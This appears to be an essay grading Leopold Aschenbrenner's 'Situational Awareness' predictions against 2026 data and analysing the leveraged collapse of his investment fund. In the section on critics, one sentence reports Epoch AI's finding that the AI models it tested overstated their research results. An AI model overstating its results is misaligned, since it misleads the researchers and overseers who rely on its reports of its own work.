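In the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner counted tenfold increases in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. He expected each to grow about threefold a year, for a combined growth of roughly tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over the four years after GPT-4. His headline figure of 100,000-fold also required a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he called plausible by the end of 2027. He concluded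 that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.

In *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective* (2025), Nathan Delisle compared the essay's numbers with public data and found that they "mostly check out". *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It grew out of a comment on Jamie Harris's earlier review on the Effective Altruism Forum. Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the analysis in that review, so the review's grades need checking against the original figures.

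The table updates the main predictions. The cluster figure comes from the research group Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026), and the revenue figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune repeated in December. The result for GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, comes from Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026).

| Prediction | Expected by | Outcome so far |
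|---|---|---|
| Models master GPQA | Within a generation or two of models | Confirmed by May 2026 |
| A 1-gigawatt training cluster | About 2026 | 946 megawatts in September 2026 |
| One company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | OpenAI at about $50 billion in late November 2026 |
| Models can do an AI researcher's work | 2027 | They do part of it |

The cluster forecast was very accurate. The 946 megawatts exclude cooling, so the whole site draws more. Metatrends' *Supersonic Tsunami* gives the industry's rule of thumb as $50 billion per gigawatt, so a 946-megawatt site would cost about $47 billion.

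The revenue forecast was clearly wrong. Anthropic's annual revenue had probably not reached $100 billion by mid-2026, since Aschenbrenner says investors expect it to earn $120 billion to $200 billion a year by the end of 2027.

The scorecard marks one prediction as wrong: that open models, which anyone can download, would fall far behind the leading companies' models. The best open models are only months behind. This error also weakens the essay's argument about China, which relied on a few American companies being able to keep their methods secret.

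Total AI infrastructure spending is close to the forecast. Stephen Witt wrote in the New Yorker, as Varun quotes him, that the essay expected this spending to rival the US defense budget by 2027, and that this had happened. Metatrends puts the 2026 commitments of the five largest US cloud companies at about $690 billion, compared with a defense budget of around $1 trillion. Witt's claim is slightly premature, but the forecast was for 2027.

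Whether the spending will pay for itself is much less certain. Metatrends estimates that a gigawatt brings in about $10 billion a year, so a builder would need five years to recover the $50 billion cost, even before paying for electricity. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers, wrote in August that large amounts of computing at short notice cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, a price at which the builder would need only one year. Such capacity is scarce, so most contracts are probably priced lower. This gap between the estimates helps explain why investors could agree that spending was rising and still disagree about what the suppliers were worth.

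### AGI by 2027

The best evidence for this prediction comes from the AI companies' own research. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (Tencent Technology, 2026), a detailed account of the November letter, lists the figures Aschenbrenner used. Anthropic's AI agents work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and its engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. The evaluation group METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that, by October 2026, the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

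Aschenbrenner acknowledges in the letter that researchers with 50 times as much code may run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips and people still have to make some decisions.

Independent tests show a similar gap. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one, designed by humans, that the models had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. AI now does much of a researcher's coding but much less of the inventing. The prediction is for 2027, so it could still come true.

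Critics had expected slower progress. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that language models "can't reason", citing abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. By late 2026, AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics. Kannegieter's other objection, that a researcher who makes things up is of little use, has held up better. Epoch AI found that the models it tested overstated their results.

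Aschenbrenner did much worse on politics than on technology. Dubach counts eight confirmed predictions about technology and infrastructure and eight failed ones about political economy. Dubach attributes this split to Aschenbrenner's method of telling one vivid story with dates instead of giving probabilities, which works for steady trends such as computing power but not for elections or changes of leadership. The equal counts mean little in themselves, because a reviewer chooses what to count and several of the confirmed predictions are closely related, such as a shortage of electricity and the use of natural gas to relieve it.

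### Were the shares too cheap?

Whether the fund paid too much for its stocks depends on when it bought them. According to Tencent Technology, it first bought SK Hynix at about 180,000 won a share, and the price later reached about 2.92 million won, roughly 16 times as much. Even at half that peak, a share was worth about eight times what the fund had first paid, so in hindsight the early price was far too low.

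That success does not show that SK Hynix was still cheap in July 2026, when the fund reportedly ordered another $7 billion of its shares. July's prices don't show whether it was, because a share price can fall steeply without any change in the company's prospects. In a simple valuation model, a share is worth next year's profit divided by r − g, where r is the return investors require and g is the growth rate of profits. If r is 9% and g is 5%, the share is worth 25 times next year's profit. If r rises to 10%, it is worth 20 times, a fall of 20% with no change in the profit forecast. Forced selling can push the price even lower. The October fall is slightly better evidence that the shares had been too expensive, because the fund was no longer selling to repay its lenders.

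Under Aschenbrenner's own forecast, fast progress in AI need not benefit its suppliers. He expects Nvidia to lose its advantage as AI systems learn to design chips and write the software for them. He also thinks more than 400 S&P 500 companies could end up with limited value. If he is right, many of today's AI shares are too expensive.

### Damodaran on conviction and debt

Aswath Damodaran, a professor at New York University, does not dispute the AI forecast and says Aschenbrenner knows more about AI than he ever will. According to Knab, Damodaran's criticism is about conviction. To hold a position with conviction, an investor must believe that their estimate of its value is better than the market's, that the market price will move toward that estimate, and that it will do so while they still own the position.

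Debt makes the last belief much harder to justify, because lenders can force a sale before the correction comes. The investor then loses both the investment and the chance of being proved right, which Damodaran calls truncation risk. He thinks investors should borrow least when they bet on young companies, whose value lies mostly in the future and whose prices may take years to correct. He applies the rule to himself with SpaceX, which he valued at about $100 a share and would buy as one holding among many, but never as his largest.

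Damodaran also argues that intelligence and early success make the problem worse, because a brilliant manager finds it easier to assume that other investors are stupid than to check whether the price is wrong. He does not blame youth, since the experienced traders and Nobel laureates at Long-Term Capital Management made the same mistake.

In July the fund owned shares worth about 1.6 times its capital and had short positions worth about as much as its capital, according to Tencent Technology's report of the November letter. Together these positions were 2.6 times its capital, so a 26% move against both would have cost it about 68% of its capital, close to the reported 67%. After the same move, a fund that had put only its own capital into the same shares, with no short positions, would have lost 26%, and no lender could have made it sell. This supports Damodaran's view that with less borrowing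 the fund would have had only a bad month. But he overstates the debt by calling it "maximal", since banks reportedly offered the fund more.

Aschenbrenner wrote in the letter that the fund had shorted Micron to protect its holdings in SK Hynix and Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash storage, but the June filing lists $5.6 billion of Micron. The entry may have been puts, or the fund may have changed its position in July.

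### Marcus on hubris and Gryc on feedback

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called the fund's collapse a "dramatic, hubris-fueled, hyper-leveraged downfall" in one line of a list, *The seven most shambolic things that happened in AI today*. Aschenbrenner has since admitted to arrogance, so "hubris" is fair, but the word describes how he ran the fund. Marcus does not claim in that line that the collapse disproves the AI forecast. The same list includes a separate report that AI systems still struggle with open-ended research, which is much better evidence about the forecast.

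Gryc (2026) argues in *Situational Awareness and the Impending Market Volatility* that the excitement and borrowing that ruined the fund had also produced its gains. He draws on research into exchange-traded funds that follow a popular theme. When such a fund buys shares, it pushes up their prices and its own reported return. The return attracts new investors, and the fund spends their money on more of the same shares. One fund in the research gained about 430% by early 2021 and then fell back. Situational Awareness could also buy with borrowed money, and its followers bought alongside it.

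This probably happened with smaller companies such as Core Scientific, but it can't explain the rise of SK Hynix. SK Hynix was worth about $100 billion when the fund first bought its shares, and a 16-fold rise took it to about $1.6 trillion, an increase too large for the fund to have caused by itself. Gryc's mechanism is a better explanation when applied to AI investors as a group, including the many Koreans who had borrowed to buy shares in memory-chip makers.

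Gryc also writes that the fund avoided real hedging. It did have large short positions, but they failed as hedges. On 2 August he correctly warned of more large swings in AI shares, which came in October, although this was easy to predict after July. He did not see Citadel's purchase as a sign of confidence in AI, and Citadel's quick resale supports that view.

### What the gains and the forced sale can prove

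Before the losses, Fortune (2025) reported that some people saw Aschenbrenner as a "rare genius" and others as a "lucky novice". Damodaran says it takes decades to tell skill from luck. The usual test divides a fund's average return above the interest rate by its volatility. If this yearly ratio is S, chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the returns after roughly 4/S² years. For a good fund with a ratio of 0.5, that is 16 years.

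Situational Awareness' gains may reflect a surge in AI shares that the fund had borrowed to buy, rather than skill. This is a better alternative explanation than ordinary luck, because the gains were so large. The chip index doubled in the first half of 2026. A fund that started with $2.60 of the index for every dollar of capital would have gained 260%. If it had kept borrowing to hold its leverage at 2.6x, it would have gained about 390%, assuming a volatility of 45% and ignoring interest. A mechanical bet on chip shares would therefore have come close to Situational Awareness' 439% gain after fees.

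Choosing AI shares in 2024 took foresight, but all the fund's positions depended on that one decision, so its two years of returns amount to a single successful bet. The essay is better evidence of foresight than the returns, because Aschenbrenner published figures and dates in advance while informed critics disagreed with him.

A similar calculation shows that the forced sale proves little. Suppose an investor considers two views of AI shares equally likely, an optimistic one in which they double in a year on average and a pessimistic one in which on average they don't rise at all. If their prices move randomly with a volatility of 60%, the chance that they fall 25% below their starting price at some point in the year is 38% under the optimistic view and 72% under the pessimistic one. After seeing such a fall, the investor should lower the probability of the optimistic view from 50% to about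 34%. The fall is real evidence against that view but far from a refutation, and it should change the investor's view of AI progress even less.

### Aschenbrenner's defense

Aschenbrenner says his errors came from things moving faster than he expected. This may be true of AI research, but it doesn't explain why the revenue forecast was too high or why open models survived. It also doesn't explain the losses in July, when prices moved against him and he had borrowed too much to wait for them to recover.

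Aschenbrenner has since become more confident about AI. He told the New Yorker that next year is the last in which anything in modern life "still feels a little normal" (Witt, 2026, *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.*). The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treats the November letter as a sign of how far apart Silicon Valley and Wall Street have grown.

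The letter forecasts that AI will make about as much progress in 2027 as it would in three years at the 2024 pace, with a range of two to six years. Aschenbrenner estimates that AI is now progressing at 1.5 to 2 times its old speed, so progress would have to speed up further to meet the three-year forecast. He also expects AI to fully automate about 95% of Anthropic's model research tasks by November 2027.

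His revenue forecast is even bolder. He expects the leading AI companies' combined revenue to exceed $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and thinks Anthropic alone could come close to that. This would be five to eight times what he says investors expect of Anthropic. He notes that 50,000 people each spending $20 million a year on Claude would be enough, and that some of Anthropic's own researchers already use it about that heavily. In mid-November, his entire fund of about 30 employees was spending on Claude at a rate of about $18 million a year, slightly less than he expects from each of those 50,000 people.
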